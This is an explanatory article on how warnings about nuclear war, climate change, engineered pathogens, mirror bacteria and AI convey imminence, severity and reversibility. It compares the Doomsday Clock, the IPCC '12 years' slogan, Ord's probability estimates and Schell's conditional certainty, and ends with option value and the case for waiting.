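# Urgency framing in warnings about catastrophic and existential risk

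## What is urgency framing?

Urgency framing is the choice of wording, dates, numbers and emphasis in a warning that a danger calls for action soon. Campaigners, scientists and officials use it in warnings about nuclear war, climate change, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI). They have to tell people how near the danger is, how bad it would be and whether anything can still prevent it, often in a headline or a single image. Their choices affect what an audience believes even when everything they say is true.

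In psychology and communication research, a frame is a way of presenting a subject that emphasizes some of its features over others. In equivalence framing, the speaker states the same fact in different words. For example, if a catastrophe has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. An official could say that the world has a 99% chance of getting safely through the year, while a campaigner could say that disaster is more likely than not this century, and both would be describing the same hazard. In emphasis framing, the speaker selects different facts. One speaker on nuclear weapons might focus on the number of warheads and another on the treaties that have reduced that number, and both could be accurate.

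The difference between equivalence and emphasis frames matters when someone complains that a warning is "framed". A listener who does the arithmetic has no reason to react differently to two equivalent wordings. But audiences who hear different emphasis frames learn different things, so they can reasonably draw different conclusions, and the fair complaint is about what the speaker left out.

### What a warning can vary

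A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that does enormous damage across much of the world, such as a war or pandemic that kills many millions of people. Writers set different thresholds for how much damage counts. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The two differ in permanence more than in death toll. A plague that killed half of humanity would be catastrophic but not existential, as long as the survivors could rebuild.

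Four features of such a danger do most of the work in a warning. Imminence is how soon the catastrophe is said to be possible or likely. Severity is how bad it would be, up to extinction. Tractability is how far action can lower the risk, and reversibility is whether something can be undone. An invented warning contains all four:

> Within ten years, a laboratory-made fungus could escape and destroy most of the world's wheat and rice. Hundreds of millions of people would starve. Stricter laboratory rules, which would take two years to bring in, would remove most of the risk. Once the fungus is in the soil, nobody can get it out.

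If the warning said "a hundred years" instead of "ten years", the famine would be just as terrible, but a government might leave it to its successors. If the warning predicted one poor harvest in two countries, it would be a matter for farm ministries, and if it predicted the end of humanity, almost any precaution would seem justified. If no known rule would lower the risk, the danger would still be near and severe, but the audience would have no reason to campaign for laboratory rules and could at best store food. If a spray could clear the soil in one season, waiting would be a mistake that people could partly repair. This last change concerns whether the harm can be reversed. Whether a trend, a level of risk or a decision can be reversed are separate questions.

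Urgency is not the same as imminence, because remedies take time. In 2019 a group of climate scientists, Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, in *Climate Tipping Points*, put this into a formula:

E = R × U = p × D × τ / T

Emergency (E) is the product of risk (R) and urgency (U). Risk is the probability of the bad outcome (p) times the damage (D). Urgency is the time needed to react to an alert (τ) divided by the time left to intervene (T). The time needed is close to what planners call lead time, the interval between deciding on a remedy and feeling its effect. The time left ends at the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent the catastrophe. That point may come long before the catastrophe itself.

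If the fungus leaves ten years for intervention and the rules take two, urgency is 2/10, or 0.2. A danger that leaves fifty years but needs a remedy that takes forty-five scores 0.9, so it is more urgent despite being further away. A score above 1 means the remedy will arrive too late. The emergency score keeps rising past that point, even though the remedy can no longer work, and the formula has no term for how much good the remedy would do, so tractability has to be assessed separately.

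### The Doomsday Clock

The most famous example of urgency framing is probably the Doomsday Clock, a drawing of a clock face with its hands a little before midnight, which represents global catastrophe. It belongs to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and nonprofit organisation that Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago founded in 1945, after the first atomic bombs.

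The Doomsday Clock was created as a cover design in 1947, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* turned from a newsletter into a magazine. One of its editors asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a physicist from the bomb project, for a design. She first considered the symbol for uranium. In *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), an essay carried by Transcend Media Service, former Bulletin director Kennette Benedict writes that Langsdorf listened to the scientists argue, then sketched a clock to suggest that little time remained to bring the weapons under control. She set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked good to her.

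The hands of the Doomsday Clock first moved in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, set them at three minutes to midnight. His published explanation was more careful than the image of the clock. He wrote, "We do not advise Americans that doomsday is near," and asked readers to prepare for "grave decisions", as quoted in the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. This first warning of its kind was therefore urgent, but it expressly did not predict that the bombs would fall within a month or a year.

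Rabinowitch set the Clock himself, after talking with colleagues, until he died in 1973 and a board took over. Today the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, whose members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, sets the Clock each year in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

| Year | Time to midnight | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
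| 1947 | 7 minutes | First magazine cover |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear and climate danger, misuse of information technology |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | The same dangers, and leaders rejecting negotiation |
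| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Aggressive and nationalistic conduct by major powers |

The clock's 1991 setting remains the furthest from midnight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the hand back seven minutes that year, past the part of the clock face that Langsdorf had drawn, and announced the change in an editorial later reprinted as *A new era* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). In 2007 the board began to consider climate change and new technologies, including those in the life sciences, alongside nuclear weapons. In January 2020 the Bulletin switched from minutes to seconds and set the clock at 100 seconds to midnight. Its president, Rachel Bronson, spoke of "a true emergency" with no margin for further delay (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020).

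Bronson described how the board sets the Clock in a UChicago News podcast a few weeks later. The members decide the time themselves rather than have a computer calculate it. They ask whether humanity is safer or at greater risk compared with last year and with all the years since the Clock began, then consider which time best conveys their message. In 2020 they went back and forth between ten seconds and twenty. Bronson was quite open that the setting is partly a judgement about the world and partly a judgement about communication.

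On 27 January 2026 the board moved the hands of the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) attributes the move to a failure of leadership. Three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers had threatened to escalate during 2025, and New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, was about to expire. Atmospheric carbon dioxide had reached 150 percent of its preindustrial level. The biological threats the board listed were pathogens designed with the help of AI, the decay of American public health, and "mirror life", laboratory-made cells built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might evade the normal controls on growth and spread through all ecosystems. Armed forces were adopting AI, which was also feeding disinformation.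 The board also listed the rise of nationalistic autocracy as an obstacle to dealing with the other threats, though not as an existential threat in itself.

The same statement lists remedies: talks on limiting arsenals, continued restraint on nuclear tests, steps to prevent the creation of mirror life, incentives for cutting fossil fuel use, and guidelines for military AI. The picture conveys imminence and severity, and the text underneath conveys tractability. In November 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' website still showed 85 seconds to midnight. The next announcement is due in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

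### What 85 seconds means

The setting of 85 seconds cannot be converted into a date or a probability. Benedict insisted that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool" and compared the board to a doctor who looks at test results, talks to the family and then judges what could happen if nobody treats the patient. That makes each setting something like a conditional warning, a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, if nothing is done. But the image easily suggests a forecast. Even *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (UChicago News, 2026), from the university that houses the Bulletin, described the Clock as representing how much time humanity has left to avert catastrophe.

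The board moves the hands of the Doomsday Clock back when it thinks the level of risk has fallen. Benedict wrote that the Bulletin had moved the hand away from midnight almost as often as towards it, but the Bulletin's own timeline is less even. Of the 21 moves up to 2015, eight went back and thirteen forward. All six since then have gone forward, and the last move back was in 2010.

Critics mainly object that the Clock's settings measure nothing definite. *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a Scientific American blog post from January 2016, pointed out that a nuclear war could happen within hours, whereas melting the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more, so one minute on the Clock might stand for anything from a day to a hundred years. On this view, the Clock actually measures how worried the board is. John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, declined to tell the writer exactly how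 the board decides. He did say that the setting is the best judgement of leading experts, not the result of an equation, and that he understood the temptation to treat it as a metric.

This reply accepts most of the criticism, but that does little harm to a metaphor, which nobody expects to have units. However, the board also ranks the present against the past, and that ranking can be wrong. In 2020 the Bulletin called the international security situation more dangerous than it had ever been, even at the height of the Cold War. The science writer Tom Chivers (2020), in *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off*, found this ridiculous. President Kennedy later put the odds of all-out war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether an early warning of approaching American missiles was real.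 Chivers concluded that the Clock is public relations, not risk assessment, and that it frightens people who are already frightened enough.

The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis. In *Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains that the Clock follows trends and takes account of how well leaders can respond. The crisis lasted only weeks, and afterwards the two governments installed a hotline and signed a test ban. Chivers accepts that the Bulletin could not have reacted in time. The explanation is reasonable, but if the Clock follows slow changes in the conditions that make war more or less likely, it does not show how close the world is to war on a given day. People can easily hear "the closest it has ever been to catastrophe" as a claim about how close war is that day.

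Adding climate change to the Doomsday Clock made its settings even harder to compare over time. The nuclear policy analyst Stephen Schwartz, quoted in The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock*, said the addition ruled out any comparison with settings from before 2007. Midnight had meant a nuclear exchange, which would be over in minutes and which everyone would notice. For the climate, Bronson said, midnight means passing tipping points whose effects people will not feel for decades.

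The Clock also has little room left to move toward midnight. The 2016 *Scientific American* post raised the possibility that the board would have to start moving it in seconds, which it did four years later. Joseph Cirincione, a nuclear policy veteran who thinks the alarm is justified, told 404 Media in *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026) that the metric may lose its power so close to midnight. He would still keep the Clock because no other symbol has caught on as well. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's current president, asked whether a plain statement by scientists would have the same global reach. That reach is the best argument for the Clock, though it supports the Clock's ability to draw attention rather than its accuracy.

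### Three separate questions

Arguments about the Clock and other urgent warnings often confuse three questions that need different kinds of evidence. One is whether a warning is consistent, which is a matter of logic. The board puts the world seconds from catastrophe and lists ways to turn back in the same statement, and a reader can ask whether both can be true without knowing how anyone reacted.

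Experiments and the history of campaigns can help show whether a warning moves people. *A Timely Prophet?* (Vuori, 2010), a study of how the atomic scientists turned a danger into a matter of security, found that their arguments appealed to reason, while the Doomsday Clock appealed to people's sensibilities. Bell reports more visitors to the Bulletin's website, which suggests interest but tells us little about what they did next. The *404 Media* reporter admitted feeling numb after ten years of watching the announcements.

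People decide whether to believe a warning based on the warner's record as well as the facts. The Doomsday Clock has stood within minutes of midnight since 1947, but the catastrophe it warns of has not happened. Benedict responded that leaders prevented it by heeding warnings and negotiating. A sceptic could conclude from the same history that the danger was never as great as the Clock suggested.

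## How do campaigns describe the nearness, severity and preventability of a danger?

The Doomsday Clock conveys a whole warning in one image. Written warnings have room for more detail, but few give a date, a probability and a remedy together. Well-known examples, from the nuclear debates of the early 1980s to a 2025 book on AI, mostly rely on one of five patterns: a deadline, a closing window, a probability, an outcome described as certain if a condition is met, or an alarm raised years ahead. Each pattern specifies part of the message and leaves the audience to infer another part.

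### The deadline: "12 years"

On 8 October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a special report on global warming of 1.5°C above preindustrial levels. *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (Watts, 2018) appeared in the *Guardian* the same day, and its 12-year figure became widely known. The IPCC's headline statements do not include that figure, but they use the year 2030, which was then 12 years away, for two different things.

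One is a forecast of temperature. According to the IPCC's *Headline Statements*, human activities had already warmed the planet by about 1.0°C, and warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC*, the report's summary for governments, put that rate at 0.2°C per decade. With these central figures, the remaining half a degree takes 25 years:

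(1.5 − 1.0) / 0.02 = 25

That points to the early 2040s. To get 2030, one has to take less favourable values from within the range of uncertainty. Myles Allen, a physicist and a lead author of the report, did this sum in a later essay. The world might already have warmed by 1.2°C, he wrote, and be warming by 0.25°C per decade:

(1.5 − 1.2) / 0.025 = 12

Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* that "12 years" is the near end of a range of 12 to 34 years.

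The year 2030 is also a milestone for cutting emissions. In modelled pathways that hold warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Inside Climate News' *What Does ’12 Years to Act on Climate Change’ (Now 11 Years)* traced the "12 years left" slogan to this figure. Scott Denning, an atmospheric scientist, told its reporter that scientists decided how much extra heat people could stand, worked out how much carbon dioxide would cause it and how much fuel would produce that carbon dioxide, then looked for a realistic path to zero emissions. By his account, somebody shortened the path to "emissions have to fall by half in a decade", and somebody else shortened that to "12 years left".

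The 12-year figure probably came from both the temperature forecast and the emissions path. On the day of publication, the Oxford Martin School's *Keeping global warming to 1.5°C will require drastic change* (2018) used the temperature forecast, announcing that the world could pass 1.5°C "as soon as 12 years from now". Senator Bernie Sanders used the emissions path, and subtracted a year, when he told voters in August 2019 that they had less than 11 years left to transform the energy system.

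Allen (2019), in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*, argues that the slogan is misleading on either of two readings. If it means that chaos arrives in 2030, an extra quarter of a degree of warming by then will not feel like Armageddon to most of the striking teenagers. If it means that people have 12 years to act, it understates the urgency. Emissions fall by about half by 2030 in the pathways for limiting warming to 1.5°C, so cuts have to begin immediately, and even then the chance of staying below that limit is only between one in two and two in three.

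The report describes harm that grows as the planet warms, not the sudden catastrophe the slogan suggests. Allen and colleagues projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. They expected one summer without Arctic sea ice per century at 1.5°C and at least one per decade at 2°C. The sea ice would return within decades if temperatures came back down, but the loss of some ecosystems is irreversible. Somewhere around 1.5 to 2°C, the Greenland ice sheet could also begin an irreversible retreat lasting hundreds or thousands of years. Daniel Swain, a climate scientist, objected to Inside Climate News that the slogan makes anything short of complete victory by 2030 look pointless, when less warming is always better than more. He also thought it too lenient for the ice sheets, which may be lost before then.

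A deadline hides the choices that produced it. Asayama and colleagues traced the climate deadline back to the 1992 climate treaty, in which governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without defining the word. Negotiators and scientists turned the promise into a temperature limit, first 2°C and later 1.5°C as well. Researchers then found that peak temperature rises almost in line with total carbon dioxide emissions, which let them convert the limit into a carbon budget, the total amount the world may still emit. Dividing the budget by current annual emissions gives the number of years left, and therefore a date. Two research institutes put countdown clocks on their websites.

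People control how fast such a clock runs. Lower emissions slow it, net zero stops it, and removing carbon dioxide from the air turns it back. But a date alone doesn't specify what counts as meeting the deadline. Asayama and colleagues warned that governments can also appear to gain time by redefining the target so that temperatures may exceed it for a while, or by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to hold the temperature down while emissions continue.

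### The closing window

The IPCC's later wording avoids a countdown. In February 2022 it warned that further delay would miss "a brief and rapidly closing window of opportunity" for a liveable future. *The IPCC's sixth assessment on how climate change impacts the world* (Chandrasekhar, Dunne and colleagues, 2022) quotes this line near the top. In March 2023 the IPCC used nearly the same sentence, without the word "brief". Carbon Brief's *IPCC wraps up its most in depth assessment of climate change* quotes the new version and adds that choices made "in this decade" will have effects for thousands of years.

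The image of a closing window lets a speaker alarm and encourage at once, because the window is still open. In *Statement by the Secretary-General on the IPCC Special Report*, Guterres (2018) said that "we are running out of time". Five years later he called the climate a ticking time bomb and the new IPCC report a guide to defusing it, according to a World Meteorological Organization press release (WMO, 2023). The IPCC's *Urgent climate action can secure a liveable future for all* (2023) opens with the remedies, which it describes as feasible, effective and available now.

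Warnings about a closing window differ in how precisely they define what could be lost. Guterres spoke of the 1.5°C limit, but a "liveable and sustainable future for all" is a much broader aim, and the phrase doesn't give a temperature at which it would be lost. A listener in 2023 could not tell how far the window had closed since 2022, or what would show that it had shut. This vagueness protects the speaker from a missed deadline, but it gives the audience nothing to check. The image of a window that shuts also fits poorly with the same assessment's finding that losses grow with every increment of warming.

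The nuclear freeze campaign described a more specific window for action. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence and disarmament researcher, wrote a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and the missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, she argued for a freeze then because the next generation of weapons would be better at destroying the other side's weapons, which would upset the existing balance and make nuclear war in a crisis more likely.

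*The freeze and the counterforce race*, published in January 1983 by the Princeton researchers Feiveson and von Hippel, argued that a government that expects to lose its missiles in their silos has a reason to launch them as soon as its radars report an attack, even a false one, or to strike first when war looks likely. Feiveson and von Hippel counted more than 10,000 new warheads in American plans, each expected to be able to destroy a Soviet silo. New missiles in West Germany would be able to hit key Soviet targets within ten minutes of launch. The article appeared under a summary saying that deployment "must stop now". This warning tied its deadline to an observable event, the arrival of particular weapons, and anyone could follow the construction schedule in the newspapers.

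Forsberg focused mostly on the remedy. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people," she explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. Earlier campaigns had mostly asked one side to give up its weapons. As Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) recounts, she told a meeting of activists that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both sides to stop. The Call presents the arms race as a trend that people can halt and then reverse, and it gives no probability of nuclear war. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, it stressed that a freeze would preserve the existing parity between the two countries and open the way to deep reductions in nuclear weapons or even their elimination.

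The nuclear freeze campaign's weak point was the time a freeze would take to negotiate. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution that made the freeze an "immediate" objective but asked the American and Soviet governments to "decide when and how" to achieve it. Some supporters of arms control objected that a comprehensive freeze would take many years to negotiate, which meant the new weapons might arrive before the treaty. President Reagan believed the Soviet Union was ahead and wanted reductions before any freeze. By the time the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, opponents had added so many amendments that both camps claimed victory. The National Academies note that one of these amendments would have ended the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set period.

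### The probability

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put a number on the danger. In *The Precipice* (2020) he estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, and compared it to Russian roulette. Bliss, in *Existential Advocacy*, a study of lawyers who work on such risks, lists the main components. Ord gave AI that does not share human aims 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and man-made dangers that nobody has yet foreseen another 1 in 30. He gave nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them strikes is

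1 − (9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 999/1000 × 999/1000) ≈ 0.16

which is already close to one in six. Nearly all of the total comes from technologies that were new or did not yet exist.

Unlike a deadline or a window, a probability estimate like Ord's lets readers rank dangers against each other. A reader who accepts his numbers should worry about AI a hundred times more than about nuclear war, at least as a threat to humanity's whole future. The numbers also imply that the good outcome is five times as likely as the bad one.

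Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century gives little information about when the danger would come. Spread evenly, the risk would be about 0.18% per year, or 1.8% over a decade. It could also be concentrated in the twenty years around the arrival of some technology, and a government would then need a quite different plan. Listeners also need to know whether an estimate assumes that people will respond to the danger. Ord allowed for the likelihood that humanity would make serious efforts as the dangers grew, and wrote that his estimates would have been substantially higher under business as usual. His figure is therefore easy to misquote as a warning about what happens if nobody acts.

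The phrase "one in six" circulates without caveats or competing estimates. Bliss reports that researchers always caution that the estimates are very uncertain and could be too high or too low by a factor of a hundred or more. The total could be a hundred times too high but not a hundred times too low, because even ten times one in six exceeds 100%. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19% on average, whereas the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that existential risk over the next century is likely below 1%.

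Probability claims also change as people repeat them. Bliss writes that about half of AI experts see a 5% or greater chance that AI will cause human extinction within this century. In the news report he cites, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction. His paraphrase makes the harm more definite and adds a time frame that the quoted sentence lacks, much as happened with the "12 years" figure.

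One of the best-known warnings about AI is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The three most-cited AI researchers signed it, as Bliss notes, and so did many others in the field. The statement describes the greatest possible severity but gives no date, probability or specific remedy. Presumably that is part of why so many people could sign it, since people who expected dangerous AI in five years and people who expected it in fifty could agree on every word. Instead of giving a probability, the statement places AI among dangers that governments already spend money on, but it doesn't specify how much they should spend on AI or what they should fund.

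### The conditional certainty

Jonathan Schell, a writer for the *New Yorker*, conveyed the same degree of alarm in a different way. *The Fate of the Earth* (Schell, 1982) described a world with about fifty thousand nuclear warheads, whose combined explosive yield was 1.6 million times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Schell said explicitly that he was not predicting extinction. A nuclear war might never happen, he wrote. If it did, the two sides might not use all their weapons, the effects on the ozone layer and the rest of the environment might be moderate, and even if they were extreme, nature might withstand them. He accepted these as substantial reasons to think extinction unlikely even in a nuclear war.

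Schell then argued that the uncertainty should not change what people do. Extinction would end every human purpose for ever, so the stake is infinite, "and a fraction of infinity is still infinity". Once people learn that a nuclear war might lead to extinction, they must act "as though we knew for a certainty" that it would. Schell says openly that this certainty is a moral rule about how to act on a possibility.

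The argument goes too far because it makes every risk above zero equally bad. If the loss is infinite, then multiplying it by any probability above zero gives infinity. A treaty that cut the risk from 10% to 1% would leave the product unchanged, and a one in a billion danger would count the same as a one in two danger. Yet Schell himself recommended partial steps. He called for a freeze "at a minimum", thought halving the superpowers' arsenals would be better still, and wanted talks to reduce the chance of war by mistake. These proposals are sensible, but they make sense only if a smaller risk is better than a larger one.

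His language about time is similar. A nuclear war could begin "at any second", and because the peril is "immediate and unremitting", every moment is the right one to start acting. This describes a constant possibility rather than an approaching event, so it gave readers no more reason to act in 1982, when the book came out, than in 1975. The book's image of a bus speeding towards a cliff, however, suggests that the danger is getting closer.

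Schell thought people could undo the decision to have nuclear weapons, and behind it the decision to live in sovereign states that settle disputes by force. People had chosen to make the weapons, he wrote, and "we can choose to unmake them". The knowledge of how to build them is permanent, and he accepted that a disarmed world could rebuild its arsenals, perhaps within months. He therefore thought lasting safety needed complete disarmament, conventional as well as nuclear, and some new political means of settling what nations had settled by war. He left the practical steps to others. Years later he and Forsberg drafted a joint appeal with another campaigner, David Cortright. They asked for much more modest measures, including talks that would begin with American and Russian cuts to 1,000 warheads each.

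*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a conditional warning as its title. "It" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task, and the claim covers any such system built with methods like today's. Conditional warnings usually describe what will happen if people do nothing, but this one describes what will happen if they act. The condition also implies the remedy, which is for nobody to build it anywhere, and Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban to ensure that.

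A claim of this form gives only one of the two numbers needed to work out the risk. If B is the event that somebody builds a superintelligence and D is everyone's death from it, then

P(D) = P(B) × P(D | B)

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the probability that everyone dies, given that somebody builds a superintelligence, at or near 1. It leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. Someone who accepts the title completely should put the risk this century at 10% if they think there is a 10% chance that anyone builds such a system in that time, and at 90% if they think the chance is 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares do not name a year either. Schell was uncertain about every step, from whether war would come to whether anyone would survive it. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain about the last step, so a critic disputing their title has to argue about what a superintelligence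 would do, not how soon it might arrive.

### The early warning

In December 2024, *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life*, by the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists. They concluded that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through many ecosystems. Immune systems recognise ordinary germs partly by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check depend on those shapes too, so mirror bacteria might escape both.

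The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells themselves, also said that nobody was close to making one and that it would take at least a decade. Most campaigners would hesitate to say this in a warning, but here it supports the recommendation that laboratories not build mirror bacteria and funders not pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerges that the danger isn't real. The case for acting early is that prevention is almost fully effective while the organism does not exist, and requires little sacrifice because no industry depends on it and no country has a stock to give up. After a release, the harm would probably be irreversible.

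The warning includes no estimate of the probability that somebody will build the organism or that it would spread as feared. It must also compete with dangers that are already here. Advocates whom Bliss interviewed about existential risk said that lawmakers often answer them by pointing to "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". People who warn early can't convincingly reply that the danger is imminent, so they have to persuade others that a distant danger can be the easiest one to deal with.

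### The texts compared

| Text | Date or period | Probability | Severity | Remedy | What is still reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schell, 1982 | "At any second" | None; to be treated as certain | Possible human extinction | Freeze, then full disarmament and a substitute for war | The decision to have the weapons |
| Freeze campaign, from 1980 | Before the next generation of weapons | None; said to be rising | Nuclear war | Mutual freeze, then reductions | The trend (the arms race) |
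| "12 years", 2018 | 2030 | None | "Catastrophe" | Action, unspecified | Implies that nothing is after 2030 |
| IPCC, 2018 | 1.5°C likely between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate | One in two to two in three of staying below 1.5°C on the modelled pathways | Graded, worse at 2°C than at 1.5°C | Emissions down 45% by 2030, net zero around 2050 | The trend, and some of the harm |
| "Closing window", 2022–23 | "This decade" | None | Loss of a liveable future for all | Emission cuts and adaptation | The trend, for now |
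| Ord, 2020 | The next hundred years | One in six | Existential catastrophe | Differs by risk | The level of risk; not the catastrophe |
| AI extinction statement, 2023 | None | None | Human extinction | Make it a global priority | The level of risk, by implication |
| Mirror bacteria warning, 2024 | At least a decade away | None | Lethal infections across many species | Do not build them | The decision, until somebody builds them |
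| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | None | Near certainty, if anyone builds it | Human extinction | International ban | The decision, until somebody builds it |

Only the IPCC and Ord give a numerical probability for an outcome without assuming that the dangerous thing has already happened. Their figures can't be compared directly, because the IPCC's is the chance that a remedy succeeds and Ord's is the chance of disaster after allowing for remedies.

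The last column matters most for whether urgency and hope can go together. No text in the table promises that people could undo the worst outcome once it had happened. When campaigners say there is still time, they mean that people can reverse a trend, lower a risk, or reverse a decision, but a listener who hears "reversible" may well think the harm itself can be undone.

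## Can a danger be near and serious and still be reversible?

Yes, if "reversible" describes the danger and not the catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so people can only reverse the decision, trend or level of risk that comes before it. Whether they should do so at once is harder to say, because they have little reason to hurry if they could reverse the danger just as well later.

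### Four things people call reversible

Decisions are easier to undo than their effects. A government that has licensed a risky experiment can withdraw the licence the next day, and its successor can grant it again, but neither step contains a germ that has already escaped.

A trend is the direction in which a quantity is moving, such as the number of nuclear warheads or yearly carbon dioxide emissions. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, so by that measure governments reversed the arms race. They have not necessarily reversed the level of risk, which is the chance of a nuclear war in a given year or decade. That chance also depends on how many conflicts could escalate and how quickly leaders must decide, and 12,000 warheads are enough for a catastrophe. Climate risk can also grow while the trend in emissions improves, because carbon dioxide accumulates in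 the air and the planet can keep warming for years as emissions fall. The time of perils hypothesis is a claim about the level of existential risk, namely that it is high now and will become very low if humanity survives this period.

Harm already done is the hardest to reverse, and researchers disagree about what "irreversible" means. In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra point out that some scientists call a change irreversible if it persists after its cause is reversed, while others look at how quickly a system recovers from a disturbance. Under the first definition, checking whether a change is irreversible requires reversing its cause, which for global warming means cooling the planet.

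Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, prefer the term "persistence" and treat it as a matter of degree. An ice sheet that has collapsed will not return for millennia, whatever people do about emissions. A lake that fertiliser has turned green and murky can become clear again, but usually only if the inflow of nutrients drops far below the level that spoiled it, or if somebody removes the sediment. People who have moved to a new communication platform can go back fairly quickly if they coordinate. Abrams and colleagues conclude that effectively irreversible changes call for prevention, whereas with reversible ones people can watch what happens and correct course.

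### A test for consistency

A warning can consistently describe a danger as near, serious and reversible if the risk is high without action and much lower with it, and if the remedy can take effect before the point of no return.

Suppose a catastrophe becomes possible in 10 years and the only remedy takes 7 years to work. That leaves

10 − 7 = 3

years in which to begin. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 30% without the remedy and 5% with it. All of this can be true at once. The danger is near, since somebody has to decide within three years, and a 30% chance of catastrophe is serious by any standard. The level of risk is reversible, because acting removes five-sixths of it. The catastrophe itself would be as permanent as ever.

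The 30% and the 5% don't compete, because each assumes something different about what people do. Anyone who wants a plain forecast has to combine them. If *a* is the probability that people act in time, the overall chance of catastrophe is

P = a × 5% + (1 − a) × 30%

which comes to 10% if people are 80% likely to act. A campaigner who says 30% and a forecaster who says 10% may therefore agree about everything. The campaigner's warning may also raise *a*, which is how a prediction can become self-defeating.

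A catastrophe ten years away can't be prevented if the remedy takes 12 years. The time left to act can also be shorter than the catastrophe's date suggests. If the point of no return comes two years before the catastrophe, a seven-year remedy must begin within one year. And "this will destroy us within ten years" contradicts "we can still prevent it" unless the speaker adds "if we do nothing".

Missing the starting date need not mean losing everything. Assume that the 30% falls evenly over the decade after the danger begins, or 3 percentage points a year, and that the remedy cuts this to half a point a year. A government that starts two years late then faces two years at the full rate and eight at the lower one:

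2 × 3 + 8 × 0.5 = 10

The risk is 10% instead of 5%, which is worse but still far below 30%. Starting late would be useless only if the whole danger arrived at one moment.

### Why not wait?

A danger can pass this test without being urgent. In the example, a government could study the problem for almost three years and lose nothing, and it might learn that the threat was imaginary. If people can reverse a danger as easily later as they can today, waiting does little harm and lets them learn more. A campaigner who keeps stressing that a danger is reversible may be giving people the best argument for delay.

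In the 1970s, economists worked out what waiting is worth. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) dealt with decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has extra value because it keeps both choices open. The development should go ahead only if its expected benefits exceed its costs by some margin. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". Economists now call the extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment.

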